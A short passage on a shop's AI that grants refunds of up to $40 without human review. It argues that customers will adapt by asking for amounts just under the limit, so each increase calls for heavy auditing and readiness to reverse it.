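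Raising the limit also changes how customers behave. Once they learn that the shop's AI grants refunds of up to $40 without human review, some will start asking for $39. The audits that justified the limit were done before customers had this incentive, so the shop should audit heavily in the first weeks after each increase and be ready to reverse it.
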